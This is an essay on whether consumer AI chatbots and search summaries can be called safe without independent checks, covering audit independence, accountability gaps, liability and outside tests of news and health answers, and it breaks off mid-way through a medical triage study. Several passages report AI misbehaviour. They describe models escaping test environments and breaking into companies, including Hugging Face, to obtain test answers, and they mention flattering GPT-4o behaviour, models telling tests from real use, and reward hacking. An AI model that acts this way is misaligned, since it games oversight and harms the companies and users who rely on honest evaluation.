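# Can consumer AI products be called safe when nobody independent has checked their outputs?

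## What counts as independent verification of an AI product's outputs

Consumer AI products are chatbots, search summaries and health assistants that answer the public's questions with no professional in between. The companies that sell them test them, mostly in private, and often nobody else has checked the answers systematically. Independent verification means checking by someone outside the company's control who has no stake in a good result. Whether a product can count as safe without it depends partly on what the words mean, and people in the field use them loosely. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, Bogen (2025) complains that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, although these activities have quite different aims.

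### From the question to the screen

Suppose a man flew home yesterday, has one sore and swollen calf today, and asks a chatbot whether it can wait until Monday. A strained muscle is a common cause, but it could also be a blood clot, which is rarer and can travel to his lungs and kill him.

The app first places his question after a block of hidden instructions, called the system prompt, in which the company sets such things as tone, length and forbidden topics. If the instructions ask for short answers, the answer may omit the sentence about clots. The product may then run a web search and add the results to his question, so that the answer relies on whichever pages came up. The model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to produce more of it, writes a draft. Filters check the question, the draft or both, and can block the answer or attach a warning to it. The app may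 then show only three lines and hide the rest, including the warning, behind a button. The output is whatever the product finally shows him or does in reply.

Together, these parts make up the user-facing deployment. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives a similar list for AI systems that act with little supervision: the model, the data that shaped its behaviour, the tools, the guardrails and the hosting. It lists them because a system inherits the failures of each part. A consumer product adds hidden instructions and a screen design, and either can turn a good draft into a bad answer.

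Testing the bare model shows fairly little about whether a product is safe for a particular use. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that permission to deploy should be given for a particular use and never for a model in general, because a model's ability varies so much between similar tasks. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex managerial problem correctly. The same model, it argues, might be fine for low-stakes drafting and unacceptable for diagnosis without a human. Models also change, so a test result applies only to the version tested. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o after its flattering, over-agreeable behaviour had already reached the public.

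The developer builds the model and the deployer offers it to the public. One company often does both, but a pharmacy chain could rent a model from a developer and offer it under its own name, with its own instructions and filters. The user is the man with the calf. The answer may also be about a third person. If he had asked about his mother's leg, she would carry the risk without having seen the screen. Or the chatbot might falsely say that a local doctor has lost her licence. Konrad and colleagues want every deployment to have a "deployer of record", a named party with primary responsibility for it, because a model that anyone can download will end up in many products that its developer never sees.

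### What "verified" can mean

In the strictest sense, an answer is verified when somebody competent has checked that specific answer before anyone acts on it. A hospital can work this way, with a doctor reading each AI draft. In a few fields, a machine can do the checking with certainty. Konrad and colleagues give the examples of proof assistants and type checkers, which check statements within a fixed formal system. These tools can't check the sentence "it can wait until Monday", because it isn't part of any such system. That takes a person with medical training, who would probably need to examine the leg.

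Having a person review every answer before the user sees it would not work for a consumer product. Suppose, conservatively, that the product gives ten million answers a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. The deployer would need more than 41,000 reviewers working eight-hour days, and users would have to wait for a review instead of getting a reply within seconds.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how much it helps to have a second AI check the first. Suppose the product and the checker each miss a share *p* of faults, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a given fault is then *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). If each misses 10 percent, both miss 1 percent when their errors are unrelated, 5.5 percent when the correlation is one half, and 10 percent when it is perfect, in which case the checker adds nothing. Adding more checkers has limited benefit when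 their errors are correlated. A panel of *n* checkers, with correlation ρ between each pair, is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so at a correlation of one half, no panel is equivalent to more than two. Shared models and tools increase the correlation. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measurement in which the votes of nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes.

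Automatic checking may remove a lot of bad answers. But a checker that the deployer runs inside the product is another filter, and somebody still has to measure how often bad answers get past it.

The second thing people mean by "verified" is sampling. A tester puts a set of questions to the product, or draws real conversations from its records, then grades the answers to estimate how the system behaves in general. The result is a rate, so the man with the calf can't tell from it whether his own answer is right. Rates of rare events are also hard to estimate precisely. If a tester grades 300 randomly drawn answers and finds none dangerous, the true rate could still be close to 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, which would mean 100,000 dangerous answers a day out of ten million. The estimate holds only if the sampled questions resemble real ones in content and phrasing, since, as Bogen notes,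 small changes to a prompt can change the output considerably. The model must also behave the same way under test as it does in use. Konrad and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, could distinguish test transcripts from real ones with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect; humans scored 0.92.

A checker may instead examine the company's own testing and claims, to see whether it ran the tests it reports, whether they were any good, and whether the results support what it tells the public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this kind of confirmation from work in which outsiders add their own methods. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026 by the AI research group Transluce, describes a recent example. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal evaluations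 capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a trick instead of doing it. The findings would be worth knowing, but the review could go perfectly without anyone reading a single answer about a swollen leg. A company that truthfully reports an outside assessment may therefore have told users nothing about the answers they get.

### What makes a check independent

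Auditors usually sort checks by who carries them out: the company itself (first party), someone it hires (second party), or outsiders acting on their own behalf (third party). Bogen uses this scheme but warns that the line between hired reviewers and true outsiders is blurred, and that independence varies a lot within each group.

Company tests have the advantage that the staff running them know the system and can see all of it. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA judged internal evaluations to be more mature and robust at that time than independent ones. It also took seriously the worry that forcing companies to publish their evaluations would make them less thorough. But it thought internal evaluations were unlikely to be enough, because people who grade their own work may be lenient. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence,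 raised the same objection in a keynote, saying that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to a write-up by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP.

An outsider can also test a product by opening an account and asking it questions. In October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after extensive testing. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product failed in five key areas. OpenAI did not have to approve the questions. However, this kind of testing gives only black-box access, meaning the tester sees what a user sees and cannot look at the model's internals or the company's records.

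Most of the argument is about the middle cases, where the company invites the checker in. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade control over the auditor from 0 to 3. Self-review gets 0, and review by a second team in the same reporting line gets 1. A separate organisation that the company pays gets 2, which is where they place most of today's third-party audits of algorithms. A grade of 3 requires that someone else appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable rights of access. Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade the evidence, and the lowest grade becomes the grade for the whole audit. An audit by someone with no ties to the company therefore gets at most 1 if its only evidence is logs that the company could have edited.

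Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that works with Anthropic and OpenAI, is funded by donations, though AI companies have also given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of a model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) rightly treat a provider's credits differently from a grant, because the provider can take the credits back. How a company picks its auditor also matters. *Outsider Oversight*, a paper on third-party audits, points to a clear record in other fields of auditors being compromised because the audited party selected or paid them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods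 for people who move between industry and audit jobs.

A company that knows the test questions in advance can fix its product's answers to them without fixing its answers to similar questions. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot designed to prevent this, in which, as three Google DeepMind researchers put it, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Secrecy helps only if the evaluator is also free to choose which subjects to test, because an auditor limited to cybersecurity would miss unsafe answers on other subjects.

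Assessors need the right to publish, or the public may hear only about good results. *Outsider Oversight* notes that a company can use a nondisclosure agreement to share the findings it likes and withhold the rest. The autumn 2026 arrangements are better, though the companies keep some control. METR will publish its assessments of Anthropic, which cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

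Access may matter most, because whoever grants it can usually narrow it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot that followed looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends fixing access rights before a review begins, so that a developer cannot restrict access once the findings become unfavorable. Adan and colleagues show that access matters even when no company is misbehaving. In a 2025 joint exercise of national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Across twelve African evaluation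 projects, teams that designed the tests without controlling the computing, funding and model access never had more than partial independence. Besides freedom from influence, Adan and colleagues therefore require that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. Being able to repeat a test seems close to essential for a product whose parts change.

An independent check can still be a poor one. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that a high grade on a badly designed audit provides "only well-attested irrelevance". CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the same centre as Bogen's survey, warns that a badly built outside assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

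### Safe and accurate

A product is safe for a stated use when the risk of using it that way is low enough, where risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Somebody has to decide what "low enough" is, and Bogen recommends deciding before the test, since a threshold chosen afterwards tends to suit the result. People may also use a product in ways the company didn't intend. A company can write in its terms that its chatbot is not for medical advice, but people will ask it for medical advice anyway. NTIA's list of what an audit should establish covers such uses, because it includes whether a system is fit for its "intended, likely, or actual" context, as well as whether it has reduced risks sufficiently. Konrad and colleagues would have deployers report what share of real use falls within the product's approved purpose. That share could be small for a general chatbot approved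 for drafting letters.

Accuracy, the share of statements that are true, is different from safety. A tourist isn't harmed if a chatbot gives the wrong year for the completion of a cathedral, but a wrong date for a tetanus booster could matter. True statements can also do harm. "Most calf pain after a flight is muscular" may be correct, but a man who reads only that line may stay at home with a clot. A correct home address can endanger a woman who moved to get away from a former partner, even if she never used the product. Two health assistants could both be right 95 times in 100, even if one makes its mistakes on trivia and the other on emergencies. To tell which is safer, an evaluator has to know which answers were wrong, who was likely to act on them and what would have happened next.

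NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) puts the duty to show that the risk is low on companies, which should prove that their systems perform as claimed. The agency quoted three advocacy groups that would have companies prove their products "are not harmful". It also thought compulsory certification of every AI system impractical, and recorded the concern that licensing would favour firms already in the market. A government could require such proof and keep an unproven product off the market without believing it is dangerous, as governments do with new medicines.

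Arguments about consumer AI often confuse two claims. The first, "unverified means unsafe," is that a product's answers carry too much risk and that the lack of an outside check is a reliable sign of it. Supporting this claim would require outside tests that keep finding dangerous answers in products whose makers had called them safe. The second, "unverified means not known to be safe," is about the evidence, and it could be true of a product with excellent answers. This weaker claim is still open to dispute, because a company can reply that its own tests and its users' experience already show that the product is safe.

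## Whether unchecked outputs leave nobody accountable

A company's claim that it has tested its own product would be easier to accept if someone could hold the company accountable when the claim is false. Many critics of consumer AI doubt that anyone can. Whether they are right depends on what accountability requires.

### Answering to someone

Writers on AI often borrow their definition of accountability from a study of the European Union. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) wanted a way to establish whether EU officials answered to anyone. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, either formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as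 a ruined reputation. The forum doesn't have to punish anyone, but some sanction must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

Publishing a safety report does not by itself make a company accountable for its contents, because nobody in particular is committed to scrutinising it. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition for accountability, since a forum, the body that holds an actor to account, needs information. A company can voluntarily agree to answer to a forum, as companies do when they invite auditors in, but if it can withdraw the invitation, it is still partly choosing its own forum.

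Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same definition to AI and illustrates it with Magna Carta. In 1215 the English barons won the right to elect twenty-five of their number, any four of whom could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, backed by armed force if he refused. Kun also includes a step that most definitions omit, which is that the company changes the product. He thinks companies submit to scrutiny when customers or the law force them to. Makers of WiFi hotspots have them tested for compatibility because nobody would buy one that fails with half their devices, and carmakers accept roadworthiness inspections because the law requires them. Kun thinks neither pressure is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

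The WiFi example suggests why customers put so little pressure on chatbot companies. A buyer finds out the same evening that a hotspot doesn't work, but the man with the swollen calf may never learn that he got a bad answer, even if he ends up in hospital.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that no independent institution would have discovered the hacking incidents that came to light in July 2026 if the developers had kept quiet. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield overstate the case a little, since Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity.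 Freedman also runs Fathom, an organisation that supports a bill to license outside verifiers. But nobody had detected the break-ins by Anthropic's models before that search, and a person who gets bad medical advice has no security team to notice the problem.

An accountability gap exists when someone is harmed and no forum can make anyone explain the harm, correct it or pay for it. Each of these failures can occur without the others, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from treating them as a single problem.

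### Four barriers, applied to a chatbot

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and named four barriers to it: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the same four to machine learning. These barriers fit consumer chatbots well. Suppose the man's chatbot belongs to a pharmacy chain and tells him he can wait until Monday, but he has a clot.

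"Many hands" means that so many people contributed to a harm that it is hard to say whose fault it was. A developer trained the model, the chain's staff asked for short answers, the search tool supplied a page about muscle strain, another firm's filter failed to attach a warning, and a designer hid half the text behind a button. Each party can defend its own part. Cooper and colleagues add that general-purpose models make this worse, because their developers design them for many uses while the deployer has one in mind. They still consider tracing such a harm a solvable technical challenge. It would require records of the instructions, the search results and the model version, which the companies hold.

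Nissenbaum also objected to programmers who spoke of bugs as a natural hazard. The excuse is more plausible now, because a statistical model will get some cases wrong however carefully people build it. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94 percent. If it performs as promised, the developer can say that any particular missed tumour was expected, and if it does worse, the developer can blame a bug. The notice under many chatbots that AI can make mistakes offers a similar excuse. The notice is true, but somebody decided that the mistakes were rare enough to release the product. What counts as unavoidable also changes over time, because once a tool can find a certain kind of error, leaving the error in looks careless.

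People can also avoid accountability by blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet played a part but intended nothing. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes how Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. Saying that a model "hallucinated" invites a milder form of the same mistake, because it can obscure the fact that someone chose to release the model to the public.

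Software companies claim strong rights over their products while disclaiming responsibility for what the products do, a barrier to accountability that Nissenbaum called ownership without liability. The pharmacy chain may own the conversation records and have terms of service under which the man relies on the answers at his own risk. Companies have also used trade secrecy to refuse outside auditors, according to Cooper and colleagues, so a claim of ownership can keep out someone who might have found the fault.

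When responsibility is this unclear, people may blame whoever was closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her main cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. At Three Mile Island, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored trouble with a filter for weeks. The *Los Angeles Times* nevertheless blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators did make serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the people who designed the control room and ran the plant received too little of the blame. She studies a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so her work can't establish how common the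 pattern is.

A consumer chatbot has no operator, so the nearest human is the user. Google defended its search summaries by arguing that users could check for themselves, but a German court rejected that argument in June 2026. The man with the calf is in a worse position than Elish's pilots and plant operators, who had training and instruments.

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), goes further and argues that nobody is to blame for what some machines do. He reasons that people are responsible only for what they can control. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting, which proves costly. The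 building's owner didn't tell the lift to do that, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it. Matthias considers having an expert confirm each output of another such machine, a lung cancer detector, but rejects the idea because the detector is meant for places that have no expert. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that there was still no accepted solution to the gap.

His argument only partly applies to chatbots. The lift keeps learning after it leaves the factory, while many chatbots run on a model that stays the same between updates, so the company can test that model for as long as it likes. Matthias also grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers. The pharmacy chain can't foresee each answer its chatbot will give, but it can measure how often the chatbot tells people with symptoms of a clot to wait. Publishing that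 figure would help users understand the chatbot's risks, though not as well as they already understand the risks of candles.

### From a safety claim to a gap

The accountability argument against unverified products has three premises, and they are not equally secure.

A safety claim encourages people to rely on a product. A company that advertises a health assistant and says it has tested the assistant for safety wants people to bring it their health questions. A disclaimer in the terms of service weakens that encouragement on paper, but probably not much in practice if the rest of the product encourages people to ask.

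The second premise is that reliance on a claim is warranted only if someone without a stake in it could have found it false. This is because a company might say much the same about a good product and a bad one. Suppose a reader thinks a health assistant is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the company would announce good test results for 95 percent of safe products and 80 percent of unsafe ones, its announcement should raise the reader's confidence that the assistant is safe only from 50 to 54 percent. A pass from an outside checker who passes 90 percent of safe products and 20 percent of unsafe ones should raise it from 50 to 82 percent. These numbers are invented, and an announcement from a company with a long record of admitting its failures should raise confidence more.

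Requiring an independent check before trusting any advice is too strict as a general rule. People sensibly take a friend's restaurant tip, because a bad dinner does little harm and they will soon know if the tip was wrong. The requirement is much more plausible when the possible harm is serious and the user can't recognise a bad answer. Even then, a chatbot open to the public partly meets it, because outside testers such as Common Sense Media can find dangerous answers without seeing the system's internals. They would need the company's records to learn how often real users get such answers.

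The third premise is that without outside checks, victims can't show a pattern and the company can plead ignorance. If one answer in 100,000 is dangerous and the product gives ten million answers a day, 100 people a day get a dangerous answer, and they don't know about one another. The man's family has one conversation, if they can unlock his phone. Only the company can look for the other 99. Cooper and colleagues describe the same difficulty in machine learning generally, where an error may affect a whole class of people while the evidence of harm emerges one person at a time. The company may say that it knew of no problem, and this may be true. It also has a reason not to look too hard, since a claimant's lawyer might later ask for every failure its testers wrote down.

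The clearest conclusion from these premises is that the public does not know how large the risk is. The company may know, and the risk may be low.

The lack of independent checks only partly supports the conclusion that harms will go unexplained. A court or regulator can demand an explanation of an answer that no outsider tested, but it has to suspect a problem first. The harms that go unexplained are therefore mainly those nobody connects with the product. Some explanations will be missing even when everyone cooperates, because the company didn't record which model, instructions and search results produced the answer.

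A lack of independent checks doesn't mean that victims go uncompensated. A court can order a company to pay for the harm done by an untested product, and the victims of a thoroughly audited product may get nothing. Cooper and colleagues distinguish an accountable party, who comes forward to answer for a harm, from a liable party, who compensates the victim. Whether the man's family gets any money depends mostly on liability law, and an audit would affect the outcome only by giving them better evidence.

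### Lawsuits instead of checks

One reply to this argument is that liability can hold companies accountable without outside checks. Schneier and Sanders call liability one of the most important ways for the public to demand accuracy. A company is liable for what its human writers publish, and they argue that it should also be liable for what its software writes, since an exemption would reward companies for replacing people. They are "OK with this outcome" if some products, such as AI lawyers or doctors, disappear because companies can't run them profitably while being liable for what they say.

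One illustration of the scale of the problem applies an error rate of about 10 percent to more than five trillion Google searches a year, which gives 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The figure is probably too high, because it assumes that every search produces a summary. According to the same source, most of the errors are benign.

Liability compensates victims, which a check alone doesn't do, and the threat of it gives companies a reason to test. It works best when the victim can see what happened. Schneier and Sanders mention the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom a Google summary falsely identified as a sex offender. He found out and sued. The man with the clot may think he was unlucky and never sue. Suppose a product's dangerous answers do $50 million of harm a year, spread evenly among the victims, and one victim in fifty wins a claim for the full amount. The company pays $1 million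 and has a financial reason to spend about that much on prevention. Under strict liability, the other victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to show that the answer caused their injury.

Outside testing would make liability work better. Claimants could use the results as evidence of a pattern, and insurers could use them to set premiums. Freedman and Hadfield say that insurers currently have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, and insurers of an ordinary health chatbot may well have the same problem.

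### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of responsibility gaps. In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts philosophers into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who think they exist but aren't much of a concern, and those who worry about them. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) and the handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) fall into the first group.

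Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a case where nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine did because the machine was autonomous. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she can't predict, without trying to anticipate the risks. If it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame, however autonomous it is. A gap could therefore arise only where everyone took due care and nobody meant harm. Königs doesn't rule such gaps out, but he says that people who believe in them haven't specified what conduct would be blameless with an autonomous machine and blameworthy with an ordinary one. He adds that even if gaps do occur, there is little reason to fear them.

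Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This is mostly a point about words, and Königs had already answered it in a footnote, saying that if gaps are problematic by definition, he would deny that any exist.

Königs's objection damages Matthias's claim that nobody is to blame, but it does much less damage to the accountability argument, which can grant that somebody is always to blame. The example of the careless engineer even supports that argument, because it shows that a company can't excuse itself by saying it never looked for failures. Somebody still has to establish that the company never looked. Königs also leaves aside the problem of many hands, which accounts for most of the trouble with the pharmacy chain's chatbot. *What responsibility gaps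 are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the usual concept with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The trouble with an unchecked chatbot is largely epistemic in the ordinary sense, because several people may be at fault and outsiders can't tell who they are or what they did.

### Judging by results

A defender of unverified products might also say that results matter more than procedures. Driverless cars are the best example. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers. If that is right, it is better evidence of safety than an inspection of the cars' software would be.

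Waymo made the comparison itself, but an outsider could check a good part of it. An injury crash leaves a damaged vehicle, a person who knows they were hurt, and often a police report and an insurance claim, none of which Waymo controls. The mileage is harder to confirm because it comes from the company. The choice of "comparable" human drivers is also debatable, since some roads are more dangerous than others and people don't report every minor crash. Still, a sceptic would know what evidence to ask for and could in principle show that Waymo was wrong.

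Chatbots have no record comparable to Waymo's crash record. Nobody files a police report when a chatbot gives a bad answer, and the harm may appear days later in a hospital where nobody knows that a chatbot was involved. The company can count answers as Waymo counts miles, but the total means little until someone sorts it by subject, because an answer about a swollen leg carries a lot of risk compared with the almost no risk of one about a cathedral. Having many users and few complaints also proves little, because people who were seriously harmed may have died or may not know that a bad answer contributed.

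It is also unclear what to compare a chatbot with. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers on similar roads. If the man hadn't asked the chatbot, he might have called a doctor, typed his symptoms into a search engine, asked his brother-in-law or done nothing until Monday. The chatbot could be much safer than the brother-in-law but much more dangerous than the doctor. Researchers could assign some volunteers to use the chatbot and others to do what they normally would, and follow both groups through their medical records. The study would have to be enormous to detect rare harms. If one user in 100,000 comes to serious harm, a trial with 100,000 people in each group would have, on average, one case among the chatbot's users, far too few for a comparison.

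A good record of outcomes could justify calling a product safe even if no auditor had ever examined its answers. But someone outside the company has to be able to count the outcomes, so the record would still need independent verification, only later. It would also come too late for the people who used the product while the record was building up.

### False confidence and delay

Certificates can do harm if people trust them too much. Suppose one million people a month act on a health assistant's answers without asking anyone else, and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, are harmed. An audit then leads the company to halve that rate, but displaying the certificate raises the number of people who act this way to three million. Now 150 people are harmed each month, although the product has improved. Whether this is worse overall depends on what the additional two million people would have done otherwise.

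A certified error rate can also become an excuse. Cooper and colleagues warn that when a system stays within its guaranteed margin of error, its makers can treat the margin as unavoidable and any error inside it as nobody's fault. Audits in other industries have sometimes given false assurance, which is a good reason to distrust a seal of approval that comes without details. A published finding is less likely to mislead if it names the version tested, the uses it covers and the failures found. The company's own safety claim has less to support it and can create false confidence too.

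Advocates of checking tend to overlook the harm that delay can do. If a health assistant would correctly send 30 people a day to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home, holding it back for 90 days means 2,700 people who don't go. Delay does the most harm where people have the worst alternatives, as in the rural areas without a pathologist that Matthias had in mind for the cancer detector. The software industry has long had an interest in this kind of argument, and Cooper and colleagues recall that it persuaded the US Congress that legal constraints would stifle innovation. The argument may still be right in a particular case.

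Settling the question would also require testing to count the people whom the assistant wrongly tells to stay at home. During that testing, a company can sometimes release the product to a small group, or with the riskiest subjects blocked at first, while outsiders grade a sample of its answers to real users. For a chatbot that changes every few weeks, the grading would have to continue after launch anyway.

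## What tests of products on the market have found

The claim that unverified products are unsafe, and not just unproven, depends on outside tests that keep finding dangerous answers. Journalists, doctors, fact-checkers and a consumer group have tested products the public uses, and all of them found bad answers, at reported rates from a few percent to three quarters. Much of that variation comes from what the testers asked and what they counted as bad.

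### Answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the largest of these tests, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions and 353 answers to local questions, without knowing which assistant had written each answer.

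Of the answers to the shared questions, 45 percent had at least one significant issue, and 81 percent had an issue of some kind when minor ones are included. The most common fault was sourcing, with significant issues in 31 percent of answers, where the linked page didn't support the claim or there was no link. Significant problems with facts or quotations affected 20 percent, and missing context 14 percent, so the 45 percent figure should not be read as the share of answers that were false.

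Gemini had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, against 37 percent for Copilot, 36 for ChatGPT and 30 for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about a third. Yet the graders marked 14 percent of Gemini's answers as significantly inaccurate, the lowest share of the four, compared with 16 percent for Perplexity, 18 for Copilot and 20 for ChatGPT. Gemini had so many significant issues because the sources it linked to often didn't support its answers. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical radio segment as if it were reporting, and its link for the segment led to a British newspaper's video.

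Results also varied by subject. Excluding sourcing issues, 48 percent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The AI companies did not control the graders, but the broadcasters that employed the graders had a stake in the result. They want more say over how AI companies use their journalism, and the report argues for it. The broadcasters' project teams rechecked every significant issue the graders reported, which would catch false alarms but not faults the graders missed. Each question also began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few members of the public would ask that, and it may have produced some of the sourcing errors.

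The BBC could compare its results with an earlier round of its own, and the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51 to 37 percent. Easier questions may explain some of that improvement. The larger project had to choose its questions further in advance, so it included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 45 percent figure, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports, although by then the figure described products more than a year old. According to the same article, 10 percent of people use chatbots for news, and that share is growing.

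Two British organisations tested more practical questions. The consumer group Which? found that Copilot wrongly told people they were always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight. ChatGPT said travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area, which is not true for UK residents, who don't need a visa. For the report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods attached to the more sensitive topics. But some answers gave outdated figures as current or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A misapplied rule is hard to notice because it is correct for people in another part of the country.

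### Summaries above the search results

Unlike chatbots, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, also reach people who only wanted a list of links. In April 2026 The New York Times published a test of them by Oumi, an AI company, based on 4,326 searches. Between an earlier and a later round, the share of summaries that were accurate rose from 85 to 91 percent, but among the accurate ones, the share not grounded in the sources they cited rose from 37 to 56 percent.

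Between the two rounds, the product's summaries became more accurate but harder to check against their links. The share of all summaries that were both correct and supported by their links fell from about 54 percent to about 40 percent.

Google objected to Oumi's choice of benchmark (a fixed set of questions and reference answers) and to its use of an AI to grade the results. Both objections have some merit. The questions came from SimpleQA, a public collection of short factual questions from OpenAI. OpenAI estimated that about 3 percent of the reference answers were wrong or otherwise faulty. This mattered little when models got half the questions wrong, but Oumi's grader marked only 9 percent of summaries wrong, so faulty reference answers could account for up to a third of the apparent errors. SimpleQA questions also have one short answer each, which makes them easy to grade but unlike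 many real searches.

Comparing a short answer with a reference answer is easier for an AI grader than deciding whether a web page supports a whole summary, so the grounding figures are probably less certain than the accuracy figures. But if the grader was equally strict in both rounds, its mistakes would distort the figures for each round more than the change between rounds. Google could settle much of the dispute by publishing a human-graded sample of summaries from real searches.

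A test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, suggests that the form of the product matters too. They built questions from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and passed them on uncritically less often than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse. This was one of the few tests to compare AI products with what people used before.

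### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing it two days later. Within weeks of the launch, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using the product for health information, according to Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

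*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the product on 60 short medical cases. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as blood results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned a friend's opinion of the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. This gave 16 combinations for each case and 960 answers in total. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians among the authors had set the right level for each case from clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely with one another.

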